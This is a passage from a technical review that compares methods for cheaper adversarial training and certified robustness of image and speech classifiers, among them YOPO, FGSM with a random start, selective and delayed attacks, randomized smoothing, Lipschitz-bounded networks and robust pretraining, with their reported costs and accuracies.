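Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, attacked a different source of waste. Their method, YOPO, repeats most of the attack computation in the first layer only. Write $f_0$ for the first layer and $p$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\delta L = \left(\frac{\partial f_0(x+\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} p.$$

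Computing $p$ takes a forward and backward pass through the whole network, but the other factor involves just one layer. In each of $m$ rounds, YOPO-$m$-$n$ computes $p$ once and holds it fixed for $n$ updates of the image, recomputing only the other factor. YOPO-5-3 therefore updates the image 15 times with five forward and backward passes through the whole network. YOPO also adds up the weight gradients from the $m$ rounds and updates the weights once per batch.

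"You Only Propagate Once" derives the method from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in control theory that gives conditions an optimal solution must meet. In this derivation, the attacker's change interacts directly only with the first layer's weights. Holding $p$ fixed is an approximation, because $p$ changes as the image changes. If the first layer is a plain convolution, it is linear, so the $n$ updates made with $p$ fixed all point the same way and amount to one longer step. This may be why refreshing $p$ matters so much. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, YOPO-5-3, which refreshes $p$ more often, reached 48.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while YOPO-3-5 reached 43.0% with the same number of image updates.

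YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes on that network, compared with 233 for ordinary training and 2,713 for PGD-10, which reached 47.0% robust accuracy. Running PGD with fewer steps was a worse tradeoff between time and robustness, since PGD-3 took 1,134 minutes and reached 39.2%. With the TRADES loss, YOPO cut the training time of a smaller network from 633 minutes to 259 and raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 46.1%.

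Free training took 667 minutes in the same comparison and reached 47.0%. Shafahi and colleagues replied that free training also reached 48.0% with the same network, the same batch size and $m = 10$. The similar results are unsurprising because free training is almost the same as YOPO with $n = 1$. The main difference is that free training updates the weights after every pass.

For language models that classify text, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also avoids sending the attack through the full model, by extracting the relevant parts and computing attacks on those. Combined with parameter-efficient tuning, which trains only a tiny share of the weights, this reduced the operations per training step by an average of 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. The saving is much smaller than the one reported for YOPO on images.

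### FGSM with a random start

Free training takes steps of the full size $\varepsilon$, just as FGSM does, yet its networks resist PGD and earlier FGSM-trained networks did not. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point made the difference. FGSM normally starts from the clean image, while free training starts from whatever change it made to the previous batch. That old change has nothing to do with the new images, so perhaps any start other than zero would do. They therefore tried a random one:

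$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_0), y)\big)\Big).$$

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50 PGD steps from ten random starting points:

| Starting change | Step size $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
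| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Change from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

In both failures, the network never trains on changes smaller than the full budget. From a zero start, a step of 8/255 moves practically every pixel to the limit of the budget. A step of 16/255 does the same from any starting point, because it is as long as the whole permitted range. With a random start and a step of 8/255, only about half of the pixels end up at the limit, and the rest fall somewhere between zero and the limit. Wong and colleagues conclude that training examples need to cover the whole range of permitted changes, and that a rough attack is good enough for training if they do.

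Both failures are cases of catastrophic overfitting, and the method is sensitive to step size, since a step of 10/255 gave the best result in the table and 16/255 gave the worst. Stopping the runs once accuracy against PGD began to collapse preserved robust accuracy of about 40%, but clean accuracy was then only 71%. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) adds that several later single-step methods avoid the collapse only after extensive tuning for each dataset and network, which defeats the purpose of a method meant to reduce computation.

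When training succeeds, the robustness seems to be real. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to check small MNIST networks against every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The solver proved that the network trained with FGSM was correct and robust on 96.8% of test images, and the network trained with PGD on 96.7%. Nobody could run this check on the larger CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for their robustness comes from attacks.

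### How much of the speed-up came from the schedule

Wong and colleagues reported training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, whereas earlier work had taken 10 hours with free training and 80 hours with PGD. But besides changing the attack, they used a smaller network than the earlier projects and borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast and cheap training. The first was a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back, letting a network learn in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second was mixed-precision arithmetic, which stores many numbers in half the usual number of bits so that recent GPUs can process them much faster.

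Fortunately, they applied the same techniques to all three methods:

| Method | Original run | Run with fast schedule | Clean accuracy, fast | Robust accuracy, fast | Time to reach 45% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 4,966 min | 68.8 min | 82.5% | 50.7% | 17.5 min |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 674 min | 20.9 min | 78.4% | 46.2% | 17.4 min |
| FGSM, random start | – | 12.2 min | 83.8% | 46.1% | 6.3 min |

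Most of the saving came from the new schedule, arithmetic and network, as the last column shows. Together they cut PGD-7 training from 4,966 minutes to 17.5, a factor of 284, with no change to the attack. Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM then made training another 2.8 times faster. In the longer runs, FGSM was 5.7 times faster than PGD-7, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower. The claim that the multiplier comes from a wasteful procedure is therefore largely right, but much of the waste was in the training schedule, and PGD-7's extra attack steps did add some robustness.

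Free training lost its advantage over PGD once both used the fast schedule. To reach 45%, PGD-7 needed ten epochs with eight gradient computations per image in each, while free training needed the equivalent of 80 ordinary epochs with one per image in each. Both therefore used 80 gradient computations per image, and they took almost exactly the same time. Recycling gradients had looked so good in 2019 partly because it was compared with PGD runs that were much longer than necessary.

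A team can easily train on CIFAR-10 for 69 minutes on one consumer GPU, so it has little reason to accept the weaker result. The case for FGSM is stronger on large datasets. On ImageNet at 2/255, FGSM training took 12 hours on four consumer GPUs and free training took 52 hours, and both reached about 43% robust accuracy. Part of this saving came from using smaller images early in training, as AdvXL later did on a much larger scale. FGSM's clean accuracy was lower, at 60.9% compared with 64.4%. At 4/255, FGSM training reached 30.2% robust accuracy, about six points below the two-step PGD network of Shafahi and colleagues, though the two tests differed slightly.

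The time saved by using fewer attack steps also depends on the number of processors, and it shrinks as processors are added. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared one-step and seven-step training under a limit on the total change to the image. With two GPUs, one-step training took about twice as long as ordinary training, and seven-step training took about three times as long as one-step training. With eight GPUs, one-step training was about as fast as ordinary training, and seven-step training took only twice as long.

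### Attacking only some of the images

Some methods keep the multi-step attack but use it on fewer images. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the computation required. If the program attacks a share $p$ of the images with $K$ steps and trains on the others unaltered, an epoch takes $pK + 1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. With ten steps, attacking a quarter of the images should take 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for attacking all of them.

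Mei and colleagues wanted better accuracy on clean and naturally corrupted images, and did not measure resistance to attacks. They started with a method that trained on every ImageNet image twice, once clean and once after a five-step attack, which took seven times the computation of ordinary training. Using one attack step reduced this to three times, and attacking only a fifth of the images reduced it to 1.2 times. Clean accuracy in these three versions was 77.0%, 77.5% and 76.6%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training, but the benefit on corrupted images shrank with each reduction in computation.

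The choice of images seems to matter for resistance to attacks. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) first ran a simple attack on the whole training set to find the easiest images to attack, then trained adversarially on those alone. It reports comparable robustness with training 2 to 3.5 times as fast. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) chose a quarter of each batch to attack, favouring images with small margins. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so an image with a margin near zero lies close to the boundary between classes.

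Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, tested the margin method again and proposed an alternative. They argue that the margin describes the network only at the image itself, and that a confidently classified image may still sit next to a sudden change in the network's output. Their method alters each image in a harmless way, for example by flipping or cropping it, and measures how much the scores change relative to the size of the alteration. It then attacks the images with the largest values. The two CIFAR-10 experiments disagree about the margin method:

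| Experiment | Images attacked | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (PGD-40 test) | All | 255.6 min | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| | 25%, by margin | 198.5 min | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| | 25%, at random | – | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Asante and colleagues (PGD-50 test) | All | 18.7 min | 73.9% | 36.1% |
| | 20%, by margin | 99.9 min | 73.6% | 31.9% |
| | 20%, at random | – | 71.4% | 32.0% |
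| | 20%, by change in scores | 16.1 min | 74.4% | 38.5% |

The times Ye and colleagues report show a reduction of 22%, not the nearly twofold saving they describe. In the later test, the margin method took five times as long as attacking every image and was no more robust than choosing images at random. That difference in time is probably due to the software as much as the method. The attack Ye and colleagues used to measure robustness may also have been too weak, because an undefended network scored 11.6% in their test, while other researchers report zero for similar networks and attacks.

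The alternative from Asante and colleagues took 14% less time than full PGD training on CIFAR-10, 56% less on CIFAR-100 and 50% less on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and it produced more robust models on all three. The 56% may partly reflect a difference in the length of the runs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images of the same size, and the new method took 16 minutes on both, but full PGD training took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100. Full PGD training also reached only 36% and 38% robust accuracy in the two experiments, while Wong and colleagues got 51% from a similar network. Selective attacks may look better against such a poorly trained baseline than they would against a good one. Neither paper reports AutoAttack scores.

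### Shorter and later attacks

A program can also attack every image but stop each attack early. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) stops PGD once the network misclassifies the image, or after a small number $\tau$ of further steps. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for all $K$ steps as usual. Early in training, one or two steps are often enough to fool the network, and the attacks lengthen automatically as it becomes more robust.

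This contradicts the argument that training needs the most damaging change. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last steps of a full attack can push an image deep into the region of another class, where the network already has correctly labelled images of that class, and that fitting both makes learning harder and reduces clean accuracy. They report better clean accuracy than standard training, competitive robustness and many fewer backward passes. Ye and colleagues object to a related method because short attacks may be too weak on difficult images, which would limit the robustness a network can reach. Setting $\tau = K$ gives ordinary PGD training, so a team can use $\tau$ to choose between the two positions.

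The easiest way to reduce computation is to start training without attacks. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) argues that attacked images help little until the network has learned basic features, and its method switches to PGD once training has stabilized. Switching only after ordinary training had fully converged did not work.

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang and colleagues tested how late adversarial training can start by replacing the first epochs of a 100-epoch PGD-20 run with ordinary ones. Each replaced epoch saved about 0.84% of the total time, so replacing 30 saved 25%. Robust accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the full adversarial run when they replaced 10, 20 or 30 epochs. It fell by one point with 40 ordinary epochs and by five with 60. With 60, clean accuracy also fell by more than five points.

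When training began with 20 ordinary epochs, CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.7%, compared with 36.3% when attacks were used throughout, and clean accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.3%. The results were slightly worse under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and about two points worse on MNIST. These baselines were weak too. The TRADES network scored 19.6% under AutoAttack, far below the 49.4% that another group reported for a ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether a well-tuned network would stay as robust with the same delay. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to try ImageNet.

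Delayed attacks save more time when combined with other methods. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (2023) paired them with approximate attack gradients, which are faster to compute. On a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training took 563 minutes and reached 46.3% robust accuracy. The combination cut that time by about 70%. Also ending the whole training run early raised the saving to about 80% and made the network more robust.

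## The case for robustness without attacks during training

Free training, FGSM and delayed attacks reduce the computation needed to search for damaging changes. Some researchers would drop the search from training altogether. The recurring objection is that such defences look robust only until somebody designs an attack for them. Athalye and colleagues supported this objection in 2018 by completely breaking six published defences. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on provably robust networks, describes the same pattern for denoisers, input transformations and detectors of unusual inputs.

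The best argument for robustness without attacks during training is certified robustness, which means a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters a given prediction. The proof covers every attack within that budget, including those nobody has invented yet. Depending on the method, certification requires extra computation at prediction time, restricts the network's design, or lowers accuracy.

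### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much. If $p_A$ is the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, $g$ gives the same answer for every change shorter than

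$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

The proof is based on the worst case, the classifier whose winning class loses votes fastest as the input changes. With two classes, that classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the change. A change of length $d$ lowers its winning probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least this winning probability, so the guarantee holds for any network inside $f$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a winning class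 that gets at least 99% of the vote, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. Run 100 noisy copies through $f$ and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how often $f$ returns the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If it is above one half, return the candidate with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound for $p_A$. Otherwise, abstain.

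This takes 100,100 forward passes per image. The second step needs so many because the sample size limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$, so the radius is at most $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

Training, by contrast, takes about as much computation as usual. The base network has to train on noisy images, or it will misclassify them during the vote, but adding noise takes almost no time. Skipping the ten attack steps of PGD-10 saves the equivalent of 20 forward passes per image in each epoch, or 100 million over 100 epochs of CIFAR-10. Certifying about 1,000 images with the same network takes as much computation as this saves.

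Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one consumer GPU, and they certified only 500 ImageNet images. A system that doesn't need a certificate can use a vote over 100 noisy copies of each image, which took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet but abstained on 12% of images. At that rate, about a million predictions use up the computing time saved by training without attacks. Smoothing therefore suits a model that makes few predictions much better than one that makes many.

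It also lowers accuracy, because noise hides part of the image:

| Certified radius, ImageNet | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate at that radius.

Several recent methods reduce the number of passes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling in the space of images with calculations on the much smaller set of class probabilities. This cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten and removes the need to train on noise. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and Chaudhari, 2026) trains a second model to estimate the radius in one forward pass instead of up to 10,000 noisy ones, and stays within 0.84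 points of the usual certified accuracy. After about 100,000 queries, it has saved more computation than the extra training used.

A third option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that takes less compute, such as a threshold on the network's confidence. An approval is wrong if an attacker has flipped the input's prediction, and they use a sample of unlabelled images to set the threshold so that, on average, the test wrongly approves at most 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, this took 51 forward passes per image instead of 2,000, with 50 for the vote and one for the test. The test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The 5% is an average over all inputs, so the errors could fall mostly on one class or one group of people.

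### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Ld$. If a team knows this constant for a network, one forward pass gives a certificate. Write $F_y$ for the highest class score. The prediction cannot change within the radius

$$R = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The numerator is the margin, which an attacker must reduce to zero. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the attacker can lower one score while raising another, so the difference between them can change by more than the distance the output moves. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this one doesn't use sampling, so it has no chance of sampling error.

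A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless $L$ is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on $L$, but usually one too high to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double the length of some change to its input, the product is over a million. The real constant is much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices, for which $W^\top W = I$, avoid this problem. They preserve all distances, so each has a constant of exactly 1, and so does their product.

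Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training was the bottleneck, since an ordinary gradient step makes them non-orthogonal. Some methods add a penalty that keeps them approximately orthogonal. Most store an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and compute an orthogonal one from it, for example $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. They repeat this calculation in every layer on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass. Most of these networks had no more than 32 million weights.

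Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update the orthogonal matrix itself:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

The program computes a skew-symmetric matrix $A$ from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, so $X$ stays orthogonal. Large networks train with small learning rates, so $A$ is small and $I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$ is close enough to the exact exponential. For larger updates, the program adds one or two more terms. Rounding errors build up slowly, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch.

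LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip the sign of its values. Their network therefore shifts some of its features one position up, down, left or right, which needs no weights and almost no arithmetic. They could not use a standard transformer because its attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

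With these changes they trained networks of one and two billion weights on ImageNet, using a separate model for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier networks of the same kind:

| Network | Weights | Clean, radius 36/255 | Certified, radius 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
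| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The larger LipNeXt took 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, only about three times as long as LiResNet, which has a fortieth of the weights, so the training bottleneck has largely gone. The accuracy is less impressive. At the smaller radius, the two-billion-weight model certified only half a percentage point more than BRONet, although BRONet had the advantage of training on generated images. At radius 1 it certified 22.4%, while smoothing had certified 37% with an ordinary ResNet-50 in 2019, though with a statistical guarantee and on a small sample of images.

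The radii are also tiny compared with the changes allowed in adversarial training. An attacker who can change every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 can move the image an L2 distance of 6.1, which is 43 times a radius of 36/255. AdvXL kept 71% accuracy against AutoAttack at that budget, with 84% clean accuracy. Its robustness is unproven, but a team would have to give up a great deal of accuracy to get a proof.

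Results are better on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt model with 512 million weights, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Without the generated images, further increases in model size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the networks overfitted the small training set.

### Interval bound training

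Another kind of certificate works with a limit on the change to each pixel. The program replaces each pixel value with the interval the attacker could choose from, then computes the interval that each unit in the network could reach. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have midpoints $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $b$ is the layer's constant term and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The final layer gives the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and training minimises the loss on those worst-case scores. This takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes and requires no search for an attack.

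However, the intervals are too wide because the calculation treats each layer's inputs as if they could vary independently. For a pixel between 0 and 1, it gives a range of $-1$ to $1$ for the pixel minus itself, even though that difference is always zero. These errors grow from layer to layer, and keeping them small reduces the network's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had made layer-by-layer bounds work on ImageNet. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes most formal verification methods as limited to models much smaller than those in practical use.

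### How a certified model can still fail

A certificate covers only the kind and size of change in its proof. It shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can have a valid certificate for "dog". With smoothing, there is also a small chance that the certificate itself is wrong, up to 0.1% with the usual settings, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses.

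Certificates can also be wrong because of software errors, so a team has to check the code even though new attacks cannot invalidate the mathematics. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the reference code of a widely used certification method. The code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than that figure allows. The power method is a common source of error. It approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates also depend on rounding errors throughout training.

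### The low-rank Householder method

Johnson and Rim's method trains without attacks, though it doesn't certify robustness. Most earlier penalties meant to replace the attack still needed the gradient with respect to the image to measure how sharply the loss changes nearby. Their method gets similar information from the forward pass.

It relies on a property of ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. For a list of values $z$ entering a ReLU layer,

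$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z + |z|\big) = \big(I - vv^\top\big)z,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of $z - |z|$. This works because $|z|$ is a mirror image of $z$, known as a Householder reflection. The program takes the difference that ReLU makes, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$, and passes it through the remaining layers with their activations switched off. The result, $\phi_\ell$, is a direction in which the class scores are likely to move when the image changes. Training then minimises

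$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_\ell L\big(f_\theta(x) + \gamma\phi_\ell,\; \hat{y}\big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the network's current prediction, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\gamma$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$. The second term penalises the network if a shift along $\phi_\ell$ would change its answer.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds on MNIST, a little over twice as long as ordinary training. By the timing formula that Johnson and Rim fitted to their PGD runs, this equals about 2.8 attack steps, so the method is cheaper than PGD-$K$ only from $K = 3$ upward. They tested all the models with AutoAttack, measuring each change as a fraction of the image's own length:

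| Size of change | Undefended | Householder | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.075 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD for changes up to 0.02, but the undefended network is also 98.6% accurate at that size, so there is little to defend against. At 0.075, the size used in training, PGD-3 was more than a percentage point more robust and took only about 5% longer per epoch. The gap widens for larger changes because their calculation describes the network only close to the original image. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the Householder model was 70.1% accurate and the PGD-3 model was 86.5% accurate.

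The robustness the network does have seems genuine, because adversarial examples made for other models fooled it less often than examples made for it directly. If the method only hid the gradient from attackers, the examples made for other models would probably have fooled it more often. The experiments show that training can work without image gradients, but on this evidence a team would do better with three PGD steps.

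### Noise and filters before the network

Preprocessing defences clean up the image before it reaches the network, and leave the network unchanged. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to every pixel and then apply a bilateral filter at least ten times. The filter averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths texture and keeps edges. They argue that noise defeats attacks that depend on a very precise change, while filters shrink any change that moves the image away from natural images. Both steps take negligible computation compared with the network.

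The noise makes the defence harder to test, because an attacker's gradient is different every time. An adapted attack averages the gradient over several random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). Stalder and colleagues ran this test on a small CIFAR-10 network at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Ordinary multi-step attack | EoT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
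| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise and filters | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| FGSM training, random start | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The preprocessor was almost as good as adversarial training against the ordinary attack. The adapted attack cut its robust accuracy by a third, even though it averaged gradients over only two random draws per step. More draws would give a more accurate gradient and might lower robust accuracy further. The noise resembles randomized smoothing, but there is no certificate because the method doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

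The paper's main results combine the preprocessor with adversarial training. A large network trained this way scored 74.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for the previous best model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, and used about 35% as much training computation. Under the EoT version of AutoAttack, the new network scored 73.0%. This is slightly below the older model's 73.7%, which is the fair comparison because that model has no randomness for EoT to average out. The new network's clean accuracy is also lower, at 90.1% compared with 93.7%.

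Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. It computes gradients on a filtered image with no added noise. Under this attack, the preprocessor still improved robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget, but its especially large advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. They suspect that this part of the advantage came from gradient masking, the weakness that Athalye and colleagues exploited in 2018. The attack took only ten steps, and nobody outside the group has yet reported an attempt to break the defence. The method may well reduce the computation adversarial training needs, but it doesn't replace adversarial training. The largest network still trained against PGD-10, which took about 20 days on eight GPUs.

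## The case for one robust pretrained model that many users adapt

A training run of 20 days on eight GPUs is a lot of computation for one team, but it would be little per team if thousands could use the result. People already share ordinary models this way. One organisation pretrains a large network on a broad dataset, and others fine-tune it by briefly continuing the training on their own data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) describes a robust version. A large developer runs adversarial training once, during pretraining, and recovers the expense by licensing the model to users who adapt it with little computation. This works only if the model remains robust after users adapt it.

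### When sharing pays off

Suppose a separate adversarial training run takes computation $A$, robust pretraining takes $R$, and adapting the shared model to one task takes $a$. For $n$ tasks, sharing takes less computation in total when

$$nA > R + na, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{R}{A-a}.$$

For example, if ordinary training on one task takes 1 unit of compute and all tasks are the same size, PGD-10 training takes about 7.7 units, so $A = 7.7$. If robust pretraining uses the same network and number of epochs on 20 times as much data, $R = 154$. Suppose adaptation takes a tenth as long as a full run. If users attack their inputs while adapting, $a = 0.77$, and sharing the pretrained model takes less compute than training each model separately once there are at least 23 tasks. If they can adapt without attacks, $a = 0.1$ and the threshold falls to 21 tasks.

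Attacks during adaptation make little difference to the total computation but a large difference to each user's. Each user needs a tenth of the computation of a separate training run if adaptation includes attacks, and about 1/77 if it doesn't.

Users have a third option, which is to fine-tune an existing ordinary pretrained model adversarially for each task. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPU time this takes with the time needed to train one robust speech model and adapt it to each task. Making the shared model robust took 18.9 GPU hours, once. Adapting it then took 0.37 hours per task, while adversarial fine-tuning of the whole ordinary model took 10.7 hours per task. Since $18.9/(10.7-0.37) \approx 1.8$, sharing took less total time from the second task onward. Making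 the shared model robust took so little time because training started from an ordinary pretrained model and ran for only three more epochs, on 100 hours of unlabelled speech.

A user of this model mixes the outputs of its layers into one list of numbers, $z(x)$, and trains a simple linear classifier on it. An attack cannot change the prediction if

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\| < m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the distance from $z(x)$ to the classifier's nearest boundary. The shared training makes the left side smaller. It searches for changes to the recording that move the layers' outputs as far as possible, then trains the model to keep them still. Each user then makes the right side larger by training the classifier for wide margins on clean speech.

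On four tasks, the shared model had an average robust accuracy of 50.4%, compared with about 2% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for separate adversarial fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was about 83% for the shared model, 86% for the ordinary model and 82% for separate fine-tuning. Compared with separate fine-tuning, sharing halved the computing time for the four tasks but lowered robust accuracy by nearly 13 points. Stabilising only the last layer produced about half the robustness gain, presumably because users also draw on the earlier layers.

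### A theorem on robust pretraining

Kumano proves that in a simplified setting, sharing need not give up any robustness. Each task is to separate two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose inputs follow

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

All tasks have the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, but each has its own random rotation $U$. The model receives $N$ clean labelled examples of a new task, followed by an input to classify. It adapts to the task using these examples, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The attacker can alter only the input to be classified. The model is a linear transformer, whose attention layers omit the usual softmax function.

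During pretraining, the model practises on $T$ tasks with attacked inputs. If it has enough layers, its robust error on an unseen task exceeds the lowest error any classifier could reach by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N},$$

with high probability. "Enough" means at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of different variances among the directions that help to separate the classes. The user needs only clean examples. Ordinary pretraining, by contrast, leaves a constant gap whenever $r$ is 2 or more, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

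The best weights for each kind of test explain the gap. If the features are independent with variances $\lambda_i$, then before rotation the best weight for feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the perturbation budget. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 10. With a budget of about 0.51, $\tau$ is 1 and the best weights are 0.5 and 0.1. An ordinary model learns to rely on the second feature because it varies so little, but an attacker can easily reverse it. More clean examples don't help, because those weights really are the best ones for clean data. If all the relevant variances are equal, both rules give weights in the same proportion, so ordinary pretraining is enough.

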